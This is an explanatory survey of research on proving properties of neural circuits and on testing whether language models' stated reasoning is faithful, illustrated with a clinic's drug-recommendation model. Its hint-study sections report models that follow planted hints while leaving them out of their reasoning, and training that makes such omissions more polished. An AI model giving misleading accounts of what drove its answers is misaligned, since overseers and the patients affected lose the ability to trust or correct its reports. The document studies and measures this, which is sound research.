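| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average. All the verified circuits are robust because the method never removes a component without a proof, so the failure rate of ordinary circuits is more informative. In the patching tests, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by zero or mean ablation remained faithful over the whole range of replacement values. Robust circuits don't have to be much larger. For handwritten digits, the patching-robust circuits had 17 neurons on average, compared with 20 for zero ablation.

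These proofs show that a circuit closely matches the model in a small region. They don't show what the circuit's components mean, or that the model is right. The method also depends on verifiers that can't yet handle a large language model.

### Compact proofs

A good explanation of a model should also make it easier to prove something about it. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no feed-forward part. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The 151 models they trained were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

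In these models, the last position attends more to larger numbers, and the head copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input 5, 10, 21, 20, the number 21 therefore gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets almost all the rest. Even if the input were 20, 20, 21, 20, the largest number would get more than half.

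There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so one can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, which is feasible here but would quickly become infeasible as inputs got longer.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Suppose the model is right on every input that ends in 20, has 21 as its maximum, and otherwise contains only 5s, 20s and 21s. Suppose it is also right on every such input with 10s in place of the 5s. Gross and colleagues prove that it must then be right when the input mixes 5s and 10s, as in 5, 10, 21, 20. The proof therefore needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst order of the numbers instead of checking every order. This reduces the work to about 2²⁵ operations, but the accuracy it can prove falls to 95.3%.

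The model pays little attention to numbers well below the maximum, so an even shorter proof assumes that they have the worst effect any of them could have, instead of considering each one separately. This proof takes 2²¹ operations and proves an accuracy of 70.2%.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵, or about 34 million | 95.3% |
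| Worst case for much smaller numbers | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they bound sums. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of y + (z − y), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The answer is −0.1, because y cancels. Bounding the two parts separately gives −10.1, because y can then be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. The average of the second part over z is −y, and moving that average into the first part before bounding gives −0.1. Knowing that z hardly matters is part of understanding the model, and here it tightens the bound without making the proof longer.

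Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as a kind of ablation. Mean ablation replaces the values of the unexplained parts of the model with their averages, while a proof has to use their worst possible values, so a circuit can score well in an experiment and still be useless for a proof.

The paper also explains why the bounds collapse. Accounting for the part of a computation we understand usually leaves a remainder that looks like noise. Suppose the remainder is a sum of 100 terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are unrelated, the sum is typically about 1 in size. A proof that doesn't establish how the signs are related must allow for a sum as large as 10. If this happened in four successive steps whose errors multiply, the proof would have to allow for an error 10,000 times the typical one.

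The four-number model shows the same effect. Its attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next. This pattern describes the product well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the leftover errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the proof established nothing useful. In another proof, a crude bound on the remainder of a different part of the model gave an accuracy of 0.0003%, while a sharper bound on the same remainder gave 63.3%.

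Multiplying out the matrices solves the problem in this model, but it takes more computation, and no method this simple is available for models with many layers and nonlinear steps between them. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise in a network doesn't build up. If they are right, a person could understand everything meaningful in a large model and still have no short proof about it. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior, which might give useful predictions but would not be proofs.

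Compact proofs may be more useful as a test of explanations. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models that the simple pattern described more accurately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the approach promising because it accounts for several qualities of a good explanation at once. Leaving out something important worsens the bound, and an explanation no simpler than the model doesn't shorten the proof.

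Even if the method worked on a large model, a guarantee of average accuracy would not be enough for the clinic. A model with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, and the allergy rule must hold for every input.

### A circuit proved in a rebuilt model

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proves exact claims about a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The proofs cover four properties over a declared domain of 1,280 prompts:

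- The circuit prefers the correct mark on every prompt.
- Changes to the rest of the text that shouldn't matter don't affect the choice.
- Each connection is necessary, in the sense that removing it changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

The circuit has only three connections. They lead from the embeddings to the first feed-forward part, from there to one attention head in a later layer, and from that head to the output. Because the final step is linear, the last property reduces to one comparison per prompt. With ε = 0.01, it holds exactly when

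(logit of the right mark) − (logit of the wrong mark) > ε × Σ |uᵢ − wᵢ|

where uᵢ and wᵢ are the output weights for the right mark and the wrong mark. The whole set of proofs took 67 seconds.

The circuit comes from a modified model rather than an ordinary trained one. Somani started with a variant whose attention and feed-forward functions are easier to verify. He removed all 25 of its normalisation steps, which barely affected its ability to predict text, and replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose which tokens to attend to. Further training adjusted only the parts that read the programs' results, and the circuit turned out to need only one of the two programs. Somani states that the proofs apply to the rebuilt model and don't show that the original attention heads worked like the programs.

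Somani rebuilt the model because searching for an exact circuit had failed. The search used one set of prompts to choose a circuit and a new set to test it. In the first two rounds, the quotation circuit was right on every new prompt, but in the third it missed one of 512. A similar task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, was harder. Its circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right in the first round and 255 of 256 in the second. It was right on all 512 in the third round, but by then it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

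Both tasks require the model to find an opening mark and copy its type, so the complexity of the procedure can't explain the difference. Somani attributes it to how training happened to distribute the two behaviours across the network. If so, the simplicity of a rule like the allergy rule is a poor guide to the size of the circuit that carries it out.

Somani also found that the model has a second route to the same answer. When he removed both of the selected heads before any reprogramming, the model still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Earlier attempts to train the whole model around the programs had restored its behaviour, but the model also worked without them. The final method freezes everything else, so training can't create a new way around the programs. The second route remains, however, and the proof that each connection is necessary applies only inside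 the isolated circuit.

One could check the choice of quotation mark on the 1,280 prompts by running the model. The proofs add the guarantee about small changes to the final vector, and precise claims about the circuit that a solver can refute. In a separate experiment, Somani wrote a program to describe another quotation circuit. The program matched the circuit on all the examples used to create the program, but a solver found a three-token input on which their outputs differed. The solver also found a counterexample for the three-connection circuit in the main result, outside the 1,280 prompts. The proof only shows that the circuit ranks one quotation mark above the other, so the full model could still write some other token.

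The clinic would benefit from this kind of proof only if it replaced the model it bought with a rebuilt one in which a written program does the important step. For a rule as simple as the allergy rule, the clinic would do better to run the program outside the model, where the proof covers every prompt.

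## Explaining a decision in the model's own words

The clinic can ask the model why it recommended doxycycline, which doesn't require looking inside the model. The reply will be in plain English and usually give the kind of reasons a doctor would accept. But the same network generates both the recommendation and the reply, one token at a time, so the reply needs checking like any other output.

### Reasoning before the answer, justification after it

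Each forward pass reads all the text so far, so a model's stated reasons can affect its answer only if they come before it. Many models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The passes that choose the drug can then depend on that reasoning. If the model recommends doxycycline first and the clinic then asks why, later passes produce the justification, so it can't have affected the recommendation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes such self-explanations as post-hoc.

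A justification written afterwards can be accurate, because the later passes can still attend to what the network computed while choosing the drug. But those passes produce text that is likely given the prompt and the answer, and likely text need not describe the decision accurately. A different model given the same prompt and the word "doxycycline" could write an equally convincing justification without having had any part in the decision.

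Reasoning written beforehand can affect the answer, but it doesn't have to. The passes that choose the drug also take the prompt as direct input, so a detail in the prompt can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The reasoning also can't include everything the model computes. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries at most 16 bits, while the feed-forward units alone compute 36,864 numbers for it. And training mostly rewards likely text, correct answers or answers that people prefer, none of which requires an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

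In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham et al. (2023) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning, or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

### Planting a reason

Nobody can determine the true reasons for an answer from the arithmetic trace, so researchers supply a known reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

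Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models this way with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is not a sign that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, they appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

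Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, not counting a hint that only reordered the options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
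| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Parameter count was a weak predictor of the rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

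The measured rate also depends on the judge. Young's alternative method searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. On the same texts, it gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, because a phrase search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. A single percentage from such a study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge's instructions.

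In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a patient who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

### Newer models

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model may be more willing to take a hint when it doesn't know the answer, so they gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly. As the hint, they put a wrong answer in tags next to each question. They measured how often each model chose that answer without the hint, and subtracted this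 from the rate at which it followed the hint without acknowledging it.

The result was positive for all 11 models, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but ranked in the middle for omitting it from its explanations. GPT-5.5 followed the hint only moderately often but was the most likely to omit it when it did. Making a model less suggestible therefore doesn't necessarily make its explanations more complete.

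Dhoot and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. After training on worked examples, the model's reasoning often described the conflict openly. The model would calculate one answer, then switch to the hinted one, writing "according to the metadata, I'll go with B". After the next stage, training on preferred and rejected answers, it followed the hint less often, but when it did, it failed to acknowledge the hint 57% of the time, up from 43%. Its reasoning now tended to give a new derivation ending at the hinted answer. This is one model family, but the result suggests that ordinary training can make a model's account both more polished and less informative.

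Developers also use monitors that review an AI agent's actions and reasoning text. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Leaving out a reason and hiding it

Dhoot and colleagues call an unacknowledged hint "concealed", but they measure only what the text contains. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint studies confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short text about a computation this large has to leave things out, but what it includes may still be accurate.

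Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

where the new reasoning is what the model wrote after reading the hint. Suppose p is 10% with no hint and the original reasoning. If adding the hint to the prompt raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If the researchers instead leave out the hint but paste in the new reasoning, and p rises to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

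Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct and indirect effects of the hint for reasoning that did not mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. When the hint was the answer in tags, the direct effect was usually larger. In the first case, the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence without reporting it. Suppose a drug company's advertisement in the prompt leads the model to list the advantages of doxycycline, and the list then leads it to recommend doxycycline. The reasoning contributed to the recommendation, but a doctor who reads it doesn't learn about the advertisement.

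Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses per question, because they expected that incomplete reasoning should sometimes include the hint. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for the other two. For the other hints, extra samples made little difference. This evidence is weaker, because a doctor who reads one explanation could still miss the hint most of the time. If each sample has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it 89% of the time, but a single explanation will omit it 87% of the time. The judge was also unreliable at detecting mentions. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the texts that did mention it. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, their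 conclusions from those tests held.

The objection is right that a test based only on the text can't show that a model hides a hint. That would require showing that something inside the model represents the hint as the cause and keeps it out of the text. For the clinic, though, an unintentional omission can do as much damage as a deliberate one.

### What a hint test can establish

The clinic could run its own version of this test. Suppose it adds "the pharmacy has a large stock of doxycycline" to a prompt, and the recommendation changes from another antibiotic to doxycycline. If the explanation mentions only the infection and the allergy, it has left out the information that changed the recommendation. One such case refutes the claim that the model's explanations always include what mattered.

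A pass establishes much less. If the explanation mentions the pharmacy's stock, the clinic has learnt only that the explanation included this factor for this prompt. The patient's age, a brand name or the order of the symptoms could also have changed the answer, but nobody tested them. Results for one kind of influence may also not carry over to another. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

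To certify that an explanation is complete, the clinic would have to show that the factors named in it are a sufficient reason, meaning that they determine the answer whatever else the prompt contains. The clinic can check this for its form by running every case, but with a free-text box there would be too many cases to run, which is the problem the explanation was supposed to avoid.

### Training models to mention what mattered

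A hint test produces a score, and developers can train a model to improve a score. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They inserted a word into a question and recorded whether the answer changed. For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Inserting "secretly" could change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model then explained its new answer, and the reward was

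1 if the word changed the answer and the explanation mentions it

1 if the word did not change the answer and the explanation omits it

0 otherwise

Without the second line, a model could get full marks by mentioning every word. Cheah and colleagues also balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer.

The measure of success was the correlation between influence and mention, which is 0 for a model that always or never mentions the word and 1 for a model that mentions it exactly when it influences the decision. For randomly inserted words, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With balanced data, a correlation of 0.536 means influence and mention agree in at most 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a substantial gain, but at least 23% of the explanations still omit a word that mattered or mention one that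 didn't.

Another experiment trained the models only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the word had changed their answer. They became about as accurate at this, but their explanations still failed to mention the word. A model that can detect an influence may therefore still leave it out of its explanations.

The improvement carried over to questions from other datasets but hardly at all to other kinds of influence. Llama, trained on random words, reached only 0.178 when the insertion was an opinion such as "my teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen showed no transfer. Explanations also became shorter, which reduces false mentions but gives the reader less context. Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels once, from the original models, so some may have become inaccurate as training changed the models. They acknowledge that part of the gain could come from the models'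 decisions shifting towards the old labels. The reward also covers only one inserted word, so an explanation can receive the maximum reward while omitting everything else that influenced the decision.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation instead by how well its reader can predict the model's behaviour on related prompts. An explanation such as "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would describe a bad policy, but if true it would be very useful to an auditor. The clinic's model might similarly state that it never recommends a listed drug. This statement is the allergy rule itself, so testing it on related prompts gives the same kind of evidence as testing the rule, and proving it is just as hard.

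### Checking explanations against a known answer

In hint studies, researchers know one cause of an answer because they planted it. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) used small worlds in which a program can compute all the relevant facts. A language model explains the behavior of an agent that makes a series of decisions, for example on a slippery 4 × 4 grid of ice. Its explanation might be that moving left was the safest choice or that the agent had reached a dead end. A model checker can compute the exact probability of success from every position and after every move, and so check whether such claims are true.

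Gross and Spieker turned these claims into questions with short answers, such as which move is best, which of two positions is safer, and whether a group of positions contains a dead end. They tested three models in seven worlds, using up to 20 deliberately difficult cases of each type.

| Respondent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

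Qwen3.5's average combines very different scores on individual tasks. It scored 0.99 on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and 0.98 on a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. On a factory scheduling task it scored 0.59, where random answers scored 0.53. The two puzzles are famous, so the model may have learnt their solutions from its training text. If so, its scores on them are weak evidence of how well it would explain decisions in an unfamiliar setting.

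Unlike hint studies, this method has an exact standard for whether each claim is true. But it checks claims about the world, which can be true without being the reason for a decision. The questions also concern the best possible behaviour rather than the agent's own motives, and Gross and Spieker note that a correct answer doesn't show that the wording matches the model's computation. The clinic could similarly use a pharmacy database to confirm a statement such as "doxycycline is not a penicillin", but this wouldn't show whether that fact affected the recommendation.

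## How faithfulness is tested and where the tests fall short

A doctor can tell whether an explanation of the doxycycline recommendation is medically plausible, but not whether it describes the computation that produced the recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to decide whether a defendant is likely to reoffend.

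They also warn against testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people make better decisions. Imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations more, so their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the answers.

### Why every test is indirect

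The obvious test would compare an explanation with the model's true reasons, but nobody has a record of those. If researchers already knew which inputs mattered, they wouldn't need a method to estimate it. They test instead for properties that they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests:

- Two models that always give the same outputs reason in the same way, so they should get the same explanation.
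- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

None of these is true in general. Two networks can compute the same function with different arithmetic, so accurate accounts of their circuits would differ. A model can recommend the same drug to two similar patients for different reasons. In the note "no amoxicillin allergy", the effect of "no" depends on whether the other two words are present.

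Researchers have often used such tests to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because the search will nearly always succeed. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so the two will differ on some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which could vary between models, tasks or regions of the input space. This approach would suit the clinic, which needs good explanations only for its own model and its own kind of prompt. However, it requires a scale for measuring faithfulness, which they left to others to design.

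### Removing the words that an explanation names

The most common scale comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its answer when it reads the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation names. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

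sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Removing the words in a good explanation should lower the probability a lot, which gives a high comprehensiveness score. Keeping only those words should lower it very little, which, confusingly, gives a low sufficiency score.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of a model that rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. The explanation names "gorgeous" and "seductive", and those two words alone get 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06, which is good. If "a witty movie" still gets 0.70, comprehensiveness is only 0.08. This suggests that the two words hardly mattered, but "witty" conveys the same opinion and can make up for their removal. If the explanation named all three adjectives and "a movie" got 0.52, comprehensiveness would rise to 0.26. Longer explanations tend to score better, so comparisons are fair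 only between explanations of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

An explanation may also score well on sufficiency only because the model gives this answer by default. Model A, which multiplies three switches to compute an allergy risk, gives "no amoxicillin allergy" a risk of 0. It gives the same risk to each of the three words alone and to an empty note. An explanation that names any one of the words, or none, therefore has perfect sufficiency.

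For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues also report the results of random scores. The table shows their results for film reviews.

| Source of importance scores | Agreement with words people marked | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
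| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights agree best with people, but LIME scores best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Ranking the three methods by human agreement gives the reverse of their order by comprehensiveness. This pattern doesn't always hold, since LIME came first on all three measures in two of the other datasets.

### Inputs unlike anything the model has seen

To remove a word, a tester has to decide what goes in its place. If the clinic deletes "amoxicillin" from "allergic to amoxicillin", the model receives a broken sentence. The clinic could instead use a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word. Masks work for models trained to fill in blanks, but Basu and Chakraborty found that they produce degenerate outputs in models that generate text. Replacing the word with "latex" gives an ordinary prompt about a different patient. Each choice changes what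 the original prompt is compared with, so the scores can differ even though the model and the explanation stay the same.

Unnatural inputs also confound the score. When the probability falls, the explanation may have named important words, or the model may be reacting badly to strange text. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average value, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

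Their remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each attribution method, they replace the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, train new networks on the altered images, and measure how far accuracy falls. A better method should cause a larger fall. The gradient, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine scores from many noisy copies of an image did far better.

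Retraining solves one problem, but the test now measures networks other than the one the attribution was supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR is more an indicator of which features matter in the dataset than of which matter to the original network. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, if an attribution method always marks the bird in a photograph, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognize.

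Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that attributions can get better ROAR results without containing more information about the model. Blurring attribution maps before the test improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add information about the model. The probable reason is that a blurred map marks connected patches, and removing a patch destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%.

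Their proof uses an image of two pixels, each randomly black or white, where the label is the colour of the first. If the model relies on the second pixel, an accurate attribution marks that pixel, but removing it has no effect on a retrained network, which can read the label from the first. An attribution that always marks the first pixel, whatever the model does, gets a perfect ROAR result because removing that pixel reduces the retrained network to chance accuracy. ROAR is also impractical for large language models because it would require repeating the training run for every attribution method.

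### Comparing explanations with random ones

Basu and Chakraborty keep the model as it is and use random explanations to account for the damage. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, alter the rest, and compute how much of the model's confidence remains:

retained = (m(r alone) − m(empty)) / (m(x) − m(empty))

In the film example, an empty text scores 0.50, so the explanation retains (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%. They then calculate retention for 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that retain less than the explanation, here 46 of 50, or 92%. If they replace the other words with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", retention falls to 39%, and the win rate falls to 68%.

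They tested attention and gradient explanations for seven language models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, meaning the explanation did worse than a random choice of tokens. Most of these were gradient explanations, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Most of the 18 did only somewhat worse than random, with just two win rates below 40% and several above 48%. But a method that does about as well as chance is useless as an explanation, and raw comprehensiveness can hide this. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, the explanation's comprehensiveness was 0.95 but its win rate was only 19%, because removing almost any text had a large effect.

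The choice between deletion and replacement moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The differences went in both directions.

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
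| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

A faithfulness score depends on whether the test uses deletion or replacement, but Basu and Chakraborty go too far in concluding that faithfulness itself depends on the method of intervention. The computation that produced the original answer doesn't change with the intervention chosen later, so how well an explanation describes that computation doesn't change either. Their practical advice to report both results and treat a large gap between them as a measure of uncertainty is still sound.

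They also compared win rates with the words people had marked as important. For three models on the sentence task, the correlation was between -0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14, but a strong link between faithfulness and plausibility is unlikely in this setting.

### Tests that disagree

Tests of written explanations have similar problems. They change the prompt or the reasoning and check whether the model's outputs are still consistent with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. A model could pass them even if separate mechanisms produced its answers and its explanations.

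One study ran the existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For the smallest Llama 2 model on the sentence task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Part of this spread comes from combining two kinds of explanation, but the range was still 1% to 58% among tests of step-by-step reasoning alone. GPT-2 scored 100% on two tests that reward a stable answer and 0% on three that reward a changed one, because it barely reacts to changes in the text.

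Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, though not sufficient. They also point out flaws in the individual tests, so the scores can't be treated as strict upper limits on faithfulness. If every test checked a necessary condition, the lowest score would mean that at most 1% of the Llama model's reasoning could be faithful. But a model can't be expected to mention a biasing cue that it never recognised. And if the answer stays the same when researchers cut the reasoning short, the question may have been so easy that the model would have answered it correctly either way.

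Their own measure, CC-SHAP, leaves the prompt unedited. It computes Shapley values for the influence of each input token on the answer, does the same for the explanation, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. Suppose the infection, the allergy and the patient's age contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the doxycycline recommendation, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the explanation. The score is

(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.26

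where 1 would be perfect agreement. The low score correctly suggests that the explanation emphasises the allergy more than the decision did. But a high score shows only that the same words influenced both texts. An explanation that falsely denied any role for the allergy could get one too, since writing the denial also requires attention to the allergy. Parcalabescu and Frank say plainly that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency as well.

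### Testing the tests

When faithfulness tests disagree, researchers need a way to decide which to trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a measure for this called diagnosticity. It is the probability that a test gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher score. Measuring it requires pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is already known.

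Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by making two copies of a model rely on different false facts, usually stated in the prompt. One copy treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer, so both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" should be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good test applied to the first copy should rate that explanation as more faithful than "Rihanna is a lawyer".

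They examined seven tests on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the diagnosticity of the tests that apply to step-by-step reasoning. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Test | Facts: Qwen, Gemma | Counting objects: Qwen, Gemma | Multi-step questions: Qwen, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.432, 0.266 | 0.515, 0.470 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.468, 0.286 | 0.490, 0.465 |
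| Insert a mistake | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.579, 0.417 | 0.440, 0.550 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.609, 0.581 | 0.510, 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.490, 0.540 |

The first row shows how unreliable a test can be. Replacing the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen on factual questions, but for Gemma it selected the unfaithful one 72% of the time. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, probably because it leaves the model with normal text, but it was significantly better than chance in only five of eight measurements. On multi-step questions, no test was significantly better than chance. Results did not consistently improve with larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

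Two other tests scored close to zero, far below chance, mostly because of how ties were counted. A pass-or-fail test often gives both explanations in a pair the same result, and Zaman and Srivastava count every tie as a failure. A test that passed everything would therefore score zero, although it would be no more misleading than a coin flip. When the two researchers converted the dots test to pass or fail, its score for Qwen on factual questions dropped from 0.824 to 0.008. The low scores are better read as evidence that pass-or-fail tests discard a lot of information.

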